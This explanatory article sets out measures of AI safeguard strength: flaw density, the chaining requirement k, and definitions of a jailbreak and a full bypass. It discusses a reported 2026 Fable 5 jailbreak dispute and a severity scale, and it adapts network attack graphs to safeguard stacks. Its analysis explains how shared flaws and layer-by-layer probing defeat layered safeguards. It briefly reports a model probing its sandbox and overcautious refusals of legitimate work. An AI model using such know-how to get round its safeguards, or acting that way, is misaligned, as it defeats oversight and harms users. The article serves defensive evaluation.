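# Flaw density and chaining requirements as measures of AI safeguard strength

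## What the measure is and where it comes from

AI developers put safeguards around their models to stop people from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for building a weapon. Two measures describe how strong those safeguards are. Flaw density is how common the weaknesses are, and the chaining requirement is how many different weaknesses an attacker must combine to get a harmful answer. The idea of combining weaknesses comes from computer security, where an attack on well-defended software usually requires several bugs.

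Most published tests of AI safeguards measure something simpler, the share of attacks that succeed. But two systems with the same success rate may not be equally safe. Suppose one automated attack succeeds 2% of the time against each of two systems. The first may have many weaknesses, each useless without two others, while the second has very few but falls to any one of them. The two would fare differently once somebody published a weakness, or once an attacker worked out which protection was blocking the attack.

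### The layers of a safeguard stack

A deployed model's safeguard stack is the full set of protections around it, and each protection is a layer. Access controls come first because they determine who may use the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict case in which Anthropic kept a model with strong hacking skills from general release and gave it only to selected industry partners and open-source developers.

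Once a user has access, an input classifier (a separate model that judges requests) can block a harmful prompt before the main model answers it. Refusal training teaches the main model to decline such requests. An output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Some developers also run a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also lists probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Account monitoring, with people reviewing suspicious cases, can catch misuse that all the faster layers missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy such combinations, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

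A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI defines it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The term covers partial success, as when a prompt gets the model to answer but the output classifier blocks the answer. A full bypass gets past every layer of safeguards and obtains the harmful output. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking, though each study sets its own threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's ranking of leading models, requires success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain.

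The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which a given attack succeeds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured something close to it on eight models with public weights. They gave each model 264 harmful prompts, first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers. The rate alone doesn't show whether those three models were robust, failed to understand the reworked prompts, or reacted to the look of a jailbreak and ignored the request itself.

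The rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attacker spent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort a bypass takes. If every system can be bypassed, a yes-or-no result no longer separates strong safeguards from weak ones, and the useful comparison is how much work each bypass takes.

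### Exploit chains in ordinary software

Attacking a computer through a web browser can require an exploit chain, a sequence of bugs used one after another. The browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a confined process with few rights over the rest of the computer. A bug in the code that displays pages may give an attacker control of that process but little else. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs a second bug to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps a third in the operating system.

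The number of bugs is a poor guide to whether a browser is open to attack. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, most of which it had found with AI models. One model found 271 of them, including 180 rated high severity. But a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In the logs, the model also repeatedly tried to leave the sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed. Mozilla does not usually build working exploits from the bugs it fixes, so nobody knows how many complete exploit chains the 423 bugs would have yielded.

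Defenders want attackers to need a chain because each extra link takes more time and money, and repairing any one link breaks the chain. Apple reports that the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones in the wild are spyware chains, which cost millions of dollars to develop and target very few people. Apple also pays outside researchers more for longer chains. A complete chain that needs no action from the victim can earn $2 million before bonuses. Taking over the browser's confined process and then escaping the sandbox earns up to $300,000, and a browser exploit that stays inside the sandbox earns less. These payments reflect what Apple wants reported as well as how hard the work is, so they are only a rough measure of difficulty.

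How many flaws an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker wants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch existed. It found that better defences on phones had pushed some attackers to chain three or more flaws, while others needed only one because they wanted less, such as access to a single application. The same should hold for AI models. Someone who wants a rough outline of a dangerous procedure may need fewer flaws than someone who wants every step, so a chaining requirement means little until the measurer has specified the harmful output.

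Chains have also become cheaper to build. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had joined four browser flaws into one working exploit. It also built a multi-flaw chain against the Linux operating system in under a day for less than $2,000. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the skill of combining flaws worried Anthropic's testers most. Requiring three flaws still makes an attack harder than requiring one, but it probably delays attackers less than it did when only a few specialists could combine them.

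### Two quantities, two invented systems

In AI safeguards, a flaw is a weakness that lets some class of harmful request past at least one layer. Flaw density is the share of candidate attacks, drawn from a stated pool, that work. The measurer has to say whether "work" means getting past one layer or the whole stack, because the two shares can differ widely. The chaining requirement, written *k*, is the smallest number of distinct flaws needed for a full bypass. If ninety-nine routes through a stack need four flaws each and one route needs a single flaw, *k* is 1.

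Suppose a program attacks the two systems from the opening question, writing a new prompt for each attempt. System A has three layers. Each prompt has a 27% chance of getting past any one of them, and the layers fail independently, so the chance of passing all three is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 2%. System B also has three layers, but they share a blind spot. The 2% of prompts that hit it pass all three layers, and the other 98% pass none. Security people would call that blind spot a shared flaw, a single weakness that defeats several layers together.

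| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that get past a given layer | 27% | 2% |
| Chaining requirement (*k*) | 3 | 1 |
| Prompts that get past the whole stack | about 2% | 2% |
| Success rate once one flaw is public | about 7% | 100% |
| Average attempts needed if the attacker can test each layer separately | about 11 | 50 |

System A does better in the fourth row. A published flaw opens one of its layers but leaves the other two working, so the success rate rises to 0.27 × 0.27. In System B, a published flaw lets anyone bypass the safeguards completely.

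In the last row, System A is easier to break than System B. If error messages or response times reveal which layer blocked a prompt, an attacker on System A can find a way past the first layer in about four tries, keep it, and start on the second. Breaking all three layers this way takes about eleven tries, provided the three pieces still work when combined. An attacker on System B has no partial progress to keep and still needs fifty tries. A high *k* therefore protects best when the attacker cannot see which layer blocked a prompt. The calculation for System A also holds only if its layers fail independently, and real layers may not.

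### Flaws are not techniques

The number of tricks in a successful jailbreak does not necessarily equal *k*. Timm and colleagues break jailbreaks down into building blocks that they call primitives, such as framing a request as role-play or translating it into a code. Their collection has 67 primitives, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. Most jailbreaks use several primitives at once, which is why the number of primitives can be mistaken for *k*.

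A prompt that mixes five techniques may exploit only one flaw. Four of the five may do nothing, or all five may exploit the same weakness in the refusal training while the classifiers fail to detect the topic. When Timm and colleagues combined primitives at random, some had no measurable effect and some made the attack less effective. Counting techniques would have overstated the safeguards' strength. Counting them can also understate that strength, since one technique can get past two layers for unrelated reasons.

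The same study compared these random mixtures with mixtures chosen by experts. The experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks, but both methods ranked ten combinations of model and subject area in nearly the same order of success, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be an identical order). Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively and had not found new kinds. That reading is reasonable, though the ten combinations come from only two models, and two attacks can succeed in the same subject area through different flaws. The result still suggests that a few flaws can produce many working jailbreaks.

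### Older forms of the idea

Engineers and soldiers have long called the layered approach defence in depth. *Defence in Depth*, Fraunhofer's collection of official definitions, includes one from the US standards agency NIST that covers people and operations as well as technology. The best-known picture of the approach comes from the study of accidents, in which the psychologist Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Flaw density corresponds roughly to how much of each slice is hole, and the chaining requirement to how many separate holes have to line up.

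The Swiss cheese model fits AI safeguards imperfectly. In Reason's model, the holes continually open, shut and move, and they line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out the model's emphasis on randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker searches for holes that line up, can try thousands of times, and can use them again once found. Layered safeguards that would almost never fail by accident may therefore fail quickly under attack.

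Another part of Reason's account applies better to AI. He distinguished the slips people make on the spot from latent conditions, which are lasting weaknesses caused by designers' and managers' decisions. A single design decision can weaken several defences, and the AI equivalent is a shared flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason to expect such flaws. The layers they studied all wrap the same underlying model, so an input that disrupts the model may also disrupt several of its guards.

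Network security supplied counterparts to both measures. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) analyzes an example network using the shortest path an attacker could take, the number of possible paths, and the percentage of machines with at least one vulnerability. The shortest path resembles a chaining requirement, and the percentage of vulnerable machines resembles flaw density. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) also lists k-zero-day safety, which counts the unknown flaws an attacker would need. The example network comes with a map of its machines and a public catalogue of their vulnerabilities. A language model has neither, so its tester has to infer the flaws from which prompts get past the safeguards.

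The parts of the measure thus come from separate literatures, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no standard metric for AI safeguards that reports flaw density and chaining requirement together. Jailbreak benchmarks measure how many sampled attacks succeed, while research on redundant machinery examines whether backup parts fail at the same time. Alotaibi and Ahmed come closest to combining the two. They observe that security writers routinely recommend stacking safeguards on the assumption that different layers miss different attacks, and that nobody had measured this for any pair of layers. Their study measures it on a stack of seven layers, but it reports success rates and correlations between layers without counting the underlying flaws.

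## Deciding what counts as a bypass and what counts as one flaw

Before counting flaws, a tester must decide what an attacker has to obtain for an attack to count as a full bypass, and when two successful attacks exploit the same flaw. Testers who decide differently can report different flaw densities, and different values of *k*, from identical test results.

A public dispute over what counts as a bypass began in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. Knowing what the model's classifiers were supposed to block helps make sense of the disagreement.

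### The safety margin

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set these classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, a disguised harmful request is less likely to do so.

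Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which led to refusals for users with legitimate work. Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, objects that overcautious guardrails keep defenders from finding bugs but don't remove the bugs.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The company expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30.

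A wide margin can make safeguards look weaker than they are. Suppose a developer's classifiers are meant to block 100 harmful test requests, and an attack gets answers to 4 of them. The developer then widens the margin to cover 100 harmless requests too. The same attack now gets answers to 2 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. Harmful answers have halved, but a tester who counts every answer the classifiers were meant to block would report 22 successes out of 200, or 11%, up from 4%.

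The margin also changes over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later adjusted its biology classifiers to trigger on far fewer benign requests. A prompt that got an answer to one of the requests no longer blocked would have counted as a minor jailbreak before the change and as ordinary use afterwards. To compare figures over time, a tester therefore needs a fixed list of harmful outputs that doesn't depend on what the classifiers block at the time.

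### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon notified Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11 (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

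Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the finding as a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. In further tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

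Government officials saw the same finding as a serious threat. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited sources who said Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that endangered national security. At least five other companies called senior officials. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the jailbreak was less risky than a broader one that would remove all the guardrails, but he did not persuade the officials.

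The export controls are weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because officials also had other concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and had not dismissed it as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

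Moussouris took a third position after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and had not bypassed a guardrail. Her view carries some weight because almost nobody else outside the companies and the government had read the report. But by her own account, Fable 5 had refused the researchers' initial request, so it's understandable that others saw a bypass.

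Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026) reported on July 1 that global access had returned, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The settlement didn't establish whose definition was right, because Anthropic changed its safeguards while maintaining that they had never let anything dangerous through.

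### What each side would have counted

Neither side published a formal definition of a bypass, but their statements imply four possible definitions. The table applies them to Amazon's finding and to one by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Xander Davies of the institute wrote on June 9 that his team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within a few hours (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps using software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak.

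| What counts as a bypass | Amazon's finding | UK institute's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer the classifiers should have blocked | Yes, though Moussouris disagrees | Yes |
| An answer that would help an attacker | Disputed | Yes, by the institute's description |
| An answer that other public models can't give | No, according to Anthropic | Unclear |
| Harmful answers across a wide range of tasks | No | Not yet |

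Anthropic's arguments fit the last two rows of the table. The company acknowledged that Amazon had obtained a behaviour inside the safety margin, but it wanted evidence of harm that only a Mythos-class model could cause. The officials' position was closer to the top rows. They maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities, and Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts saying the officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. According to many of the security experts Herrera and Nolan describe, every current model would fail that test, which makes it useless for comparing models.

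Anthropic's standard also has a weakness. Showing that weaker models can produce the same outputs is good evidence that those outputs were harmless, but much weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because researchers may demonstrate a technique on easy targets and later find that it works on hard ones. Anthropic says that this technique reached only one routine kind of defensive work. The direct way to check is to use the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss and count how many Fable 5 finds.

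Anthropic's rules include a comparison with other models. In describing its classifiers, Anthropic says it wants to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It classes the discovery of easier ones as low-risk, although the margin still blocks many such requests. Finding the same bug can therefore count as harmful in June and low-risk in December if a competitor releases a model in between that finds it easily. Others can repeat the classification only if the tester names the comparison models and the date.

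The number of layers an attack gets past also matters. Shortly before the export controls, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass of its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes talking a model out of a refusal from defeating a separate classifier. An attack that does only the first has exploited a flaw in the refusal training, but it isn't a full bypass.

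A full bypass might therefore be defined as "a working exploit for a vulnerability that three named public models fail to exploit, obtained with all layers switched on". A measure of breadth would also need a threshold, such as FAR.AI's 75% of requests or a lower one. The definition has to be chosen before testing, because afterwards the developer and the attacker will know which definition favours them.

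### Rating severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July 2026 it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

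A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If that score is zero, the reviewer stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores zero.

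*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Another of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the rating falls to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

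The example shows why a severity rating can't also measure safeguard strength. The rating falls when other tools catch up and rises when somebody publishes the technique, even if the developer hasn't changed the safeguards. It also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can act on a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities on which Anthropic modelled its idea, has similar gaps. For example, its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability.

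Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain and so CJS-0 overall. An official who believed that the technique reached Mythos-level skills would have scored it higher. The scale would at least have narrowed the argument to a question that testing could answer, but it would also have let a company grade a failure of its own product. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to own such a scale. Gleave, who leads the established tester FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies contest the severity of findings even from testers like his, which is some reason to worry about leaving the scale with developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed its own CVSS-style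 system by November.

In Anthropic's draft, chaining affects a jailbreak's rating only through the reviewer's judgement. The summed score sets the minimum rating, which the reviewer may raise. One permitted reason is that the jailbreak can be combined with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. (Others include an especially dangerous output and a weakness that will take a long time to fix.) The reviewer doesn't have to record how many findings an attacker would need to combine, so nobody could work out *k* from a list of CJS ratings.

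The four axes also suit complete jailbreaks better than parts of one. A trick that gets past the input classifier but leaves the model refusing gives an attacker no new capability, so on its own it would rate CJS-0, even though it may be one of the two flaws needed for a full bypass. A reviewer could use the linking rule to raise its rating, but only after noticing that the two flaws work together.

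### Telling flaws apart

Once a tester has decided what outcome counts as a bypass, they need to sort the successful attacks into flaws. The easiest method is to count every successful prompt, but this mostly measures how long the tester kept going, since a program can produce thousands of small variations on one prompt. FAR.AI corrects for near-duplicates for this reason.

Counting techniques removes most of that inflation and fits the CJS scale, which rates one technique at a time. But several techniques can exploit a single flaw, as Timm and colleagues' comparison of expert and random attacks suggested.

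A tester who can see each layer's decisions could count the layers each attack got past. This is closer to the idea of a chain, and the developer learns which layers failed. But if several layers share a flaw, this method counts it once for every layer it defeats, which makes the stack look harder to break than it is.

Counting repairs best fits the definition of a flaw. Two attacks exploit the same flaw if one specific repair stops both, and different flaws if each needs its own. The UK institute's jailbreak began with single answers and grew to cover tasks with several steps. It would probably be one flaw if we counted techniques, but at least two if a repair stopped the single answers and the longer tasks still worked.

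Suppose a tester has ten prompts that each achieve a full bypass of a stack with three layers: an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier. Five prompts use one technique, three use another, and two use a third. The developer finds that all three layers were trained on the same set of examples, which left out one subject. After the developer adds examples of that subject and retrains, every layer catches all ten prompts. The table compares this case with one in which the three layers missed the prompts for three unrelated reasons.

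| What the tester counts | Flaws if the layers share one cause | *k* | Flaws if the causes are separate | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Techniques | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Layers defeated | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repairs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

*k* is the smallest number of flaws that any of the ten prompts uses. The same ten prompts can count as ten flaws, three or one. The two cases can be told apart only by counting repairs, and they differ in the same way as Systems A and B. One published weakness is enough for a full bypass only when the layers fail for the same reason.

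Testers can easily misapply the repair rule, because repairing any single link breaks a chain. If the developer had fixed only the input classifier, all ten full bypasses would have stopped working, whether or not they shared a cause. A tester who saw one repair stop ten attacks might report one flaw when there were three. To avoid this, the tester has to run the prompts against each layer separately after the repair. If the refusal training and output classifier still miss the prompts, those weaknesses remain, and an attacker who finds a new way past the input classifier can exploit them again.

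The repair also has to be narrow, because a developer could stop all ten prompts by blocking every question about computers, which would make any collection of flaws look like one. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report had a milder version of this problem. The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, so part of its effect may have come from a wider margin. A tester should measure how many harmless requests the model refuses before and after a repair, and be wary of using the repair to count flaws if that number rises sharply.

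Outside testers usually can't retrain a model or see which layer blocked a prompt. They can count prompts and techniques, say which they counted, and treat the number of flaws as uncertain until the developer has made repairs. Government testers are better placed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier, and Anthropic has promised to share future repairs for independent testing. If government testers also had access to the separate layers, they could run the same saved prompts before and after each repair and count the flaws directly.

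## Counting the flaws an attack must combine

Once testers can tell flaws apart, they can ask how many an attacker needs. Network security researchers developed a method for this years before anyone put classifiers around a language model. In *k-Zero Day Safety* (2010), Wang, Singhal and colleagues proposed scoring a network by the smallest number of unknown flaws an attacker would have to combine to reach something valuable in it. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2014) published a fuller version with more worked cases. The chaining requirement, *k*, applies the same idea to a safeguard stack.

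### Counting instead of ranking

A zero-day flaw is a flaw the defender doesn't yet know about. Critics had called the risk from such flaws unmeasurable. Scores such as CVSS rate only known flaws. Software flaws are also harder to predict than hardware faults, and nobody has a good model of how attackers find them. But comparing the security of networks is of little use if the comparison ignores unknown flaws, because a carefully configured network is no safer than a careless one if a single unknown flaw lets an attacker into both.

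Wang and colleagues couldn't rank unknown flaws by likelihood, so they counted how many an attack needs. An attacker who needs three zero-day flaws must have all three at once, and all three must work on the same network. Each flaw works only until the defender finds and fixes it. Three are therefore harder to assemble than one, even if nobody knows how hard any of them is to find.

If flaws turned up independently, the chance of having all *k* of them would fall exponentially as *k* rose. The method doesn't assume independence, so it ranks networks without giving probabilities. A network with a *k* of 3 ranks above one with a *k* of 2, but the numbers don't show how much safer it is.

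Stuxnet, a piece of malware that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-day flaws.

### From a network map to an attack graph

The method starts with a map of the network that lists the machines (including firewalls), the services each one offers to other machines, the levels of control a user can have on each machine, and which machines can connect to each other. The map leaves out programs that run only locally because there are too many to list. It includes connections that a firewall currently blocks, because an attacker who defeats the firewall could reopen them.

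The analyst then assumes that every service has an unknown flaw. To exploit it, an attacker needs a foothold on a machine that can connect to the target, and the target must be running the service. The analyst also assumes that a successful exploit could give the attacker any level of control over the target. Both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so any error in *k* is more likely to make it too low than too high.

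An attack graph joins these steps with arrows that lead into each exploit from the conditions it needs and out of it to the conditions it creates. An attack route is a sequence of exploits in which every condition an exploit needs either held at the start or came from an earlier exploit. Exploits for known, unpatched flaws also appear in the graph, but they don't add to the count.

Two exploits on a route count as one flaw in either of two cases. They may use the same weakness, as when two machines run the same software. Or breaking into a service may already give the attacker control of the whole machine, because nothing isolates the service, so that taking control isn't a separate achievement. For a target *a*, the metric is:

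*k*(*a*) = the minimum of *D*(*q*) over all routes *q* that reach *a*

Here *D*(*q*) is the number of distinct unknown flaws on route *q*, defined as the size of the largest set of zero-day exploits on *q* in which no two count as the same flaw. The formula takes the minimum because an attacker can choose the route that needs the fewest flaws.

For a network with several targets, Wang and colleagues average the separate values of *k*, giving more weight to more valuable targets. For AI safeguards, it is better to report *k* separately for each kind of harm. If a stack had a *k* of 5 for chemical weapons and 1 for hacking, an equally weighted average would be 3, even though one flaw would be enough to get help with hacking.

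### A worked network example

A simple example of the method has two machines and a firewall. An outside attacker wants full control of machine 2, which runs a remote login service called SSH. Machine 1 runs SSH and a web server. The firewall lets outsiders connect to machine 1 but not to machine 2. None of the software has a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would report the network as secure.

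The administrator can let anyone connect to SSH on machine 1, or add a filter that accepts connections only from approved addresses. The scanner's report gives no reason to add the filter, but counting the unknown flaws an attack must combine does.

| Route to machine 2 | Flaws needed without the filter | Flaws needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on machine 1, then SSH on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
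| SSH on machine 1, then SSH on machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then SSH on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ***k*** | **1** | **2** |

The difference comes from the second route, where one flaw opens both machines because they run the same login software. With the filter in place, the attacker must also find a flaw in the filter. The administrator could then raise *k* to 3 by isolating SSH on machine 2, so that breaking into the service no longer gave control of the machine. All three routes end there, so each would require another flaw.

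Other cases in the 2014 paper show that intuition can be unreliable. If an attacker needs to break into only one of three web servers running identical software, replacing them with three different products doesn't change *k*, even though the shared software looks like an obvious weakness. In another network, adding a backup server left *k* at 2, raised it to 3 or lowered it to 1, depending on where the administrator put it. *k* fell when the backup opened a path through machines with a known flaw.

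Patching a known flaw doesn't always increase *k* either. In one network, a known flaw in a file-transfer service made no difference to *k* because the attacker's shortest route didn't use that service.

### The cost of computing k

To find *k* exactly, the algorithm works backwards from the target and lists every minimal combination of exploits that reaches it. It counts the distinct flaws in each combination and takes the smallest number. The list can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Wang and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

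Checking whether *k* exceeds some small number is much easier. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues established in about 20 seconds that *k* was more than 3 on a graph with 80,000 nodes. They did this without building the whole graph in advance, which is often impossible for large networks.

They also designed a faster search that follows only the most promising routes. Because it stops at a route that works, it can overestimate *k* but never underestimate it. In tests on small graphs, the search at its crudest setting returned about 1.4 times the true *k*. On the two-machine network without the filter, it could start at the firewall and return 2, although the true value is 1.

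A safeguard stack has only a handful of layers, so computing power isn't the problem. But people who test AI models by attacking them have the same limitation as that fast search. If they find a full bypass that uses two flaws, they have shown that *k* is at most 2. To show that *k* is at least 2, they would have to rule out every bypass that needs only one flaw, which is far harder.

### A safeguard stack as an attack graph

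A request fully bypasses a stack with an input classifier, a refusal-trained model and an output classifier only if it reaches the model, the model answers it, and the answer reaches the user. Each step in the graph makes the next one possible.

Suppose testers have found five flaws. Flaw A affects only the input classifier, B only the model, and C only the output classifier. Flaw D makes both classifiers misread the same class of requests. Flaw S, a shared flaw, makes all three layers misread a class of requests.

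| Route | Past the input classifier | Past the model's refusal | Past the output classifier | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | 3 |
| 2 | D | B | D | 2 |
| 3 | S | S | S | 1 |

The value of *k* is 1 because of route 3. As with the SSH flaw in the network example, an attacker who uses flaw S still takes every step but has to find only one weakness.

The table also shows which repairs would help. Repairing A leaves *k* at 1, because route 3 doesn't use A. Repairing S raises *k* to 2, and then repairing D raises it to 3. If the developer repaired S and B, no route in the table would work. Attackers might still break the stack through routes that the testers haven't found.

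The network metric counts only unknown flaws. Suppose the developer has repaired S but not D, and somebody publishes D. An attacker on route 2 now has to find only B, so *k* on the network definition falls from 2 to 1. On the safeguard definition, *k* stays at 2 because a full bypass still combines two flaws. The total is useful for describing how the stack is built, and the number still unpublished is useful for describing how much an attacker has left to find.

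### Which extra layers raise k

A developer who wants a higher *k* might add a fourth layer. The next table compares two options for that layer, a second copy of the input classifier and a probe that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. Both are added to the original stack, with all five flaws unrepaired. The only way past the probe is a new flaw, P, except in the last row, where S fools the probe too.

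| Added layer | Flaws on route 1 | Flaws on route 2 | Flaws on route 3 | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second copy of the input classifier | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe that S doesn't fool | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probe that S also fools | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so an attack that gets past one also gets past the other. The probe uses different evidence, so it may catch requests that the text-based layers misclassify. But if the model itself misinterprets a request, its internal activity may look harmless too, and then the probe adds nothing on route 3.

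Some evidence suggests that different kinds of layer fail in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that probes and external classifiers made more independent errors than pairs of external classifiers. A probe combined with a small classifier also resisted attacks better than a combination of classifiers that used more compute. These results are a good reason to choose the probe, but they don't prove that *k*, the number of flaws an attack must combine, went up, because a single flaw shared by all the layers would keep it at 1.

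Some layers stop almost no attacks and so add nothing to *k*, but counting the layers in a diagram of the stack would give them all equal credit. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model (a separate model that screens for harmful content) and six other safeguards. Without any safeguard, their attack succeeded about 74% of the time. Five of the six other safeguards left that rate roughly unchanged, while the guard model cut it to 3%.

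An extra layer also has to cover every route an attacker could take. If a service sent some requests to one classifier and the rest to a different one, an attacker would need to beat only one of them. *Network Diversity*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of this problem in a network that an attacker can enter through either of two services. With the paper's assumed probabilities, the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time if the services run the same software and about 15% if they run different software, because the second product gives the attacker another chance. One flaw is enough in both cases, so *k* is the same.

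### Differences between networks and AI models

A network administrator can usually get a list of machines and services. A scan misses services hidden by a firewall, so someone also has to read each machine's configuration. An AI developer can draw the layers of a safeguard stack just as easily, but has no list of the kinds of request that each layer will misclassify.

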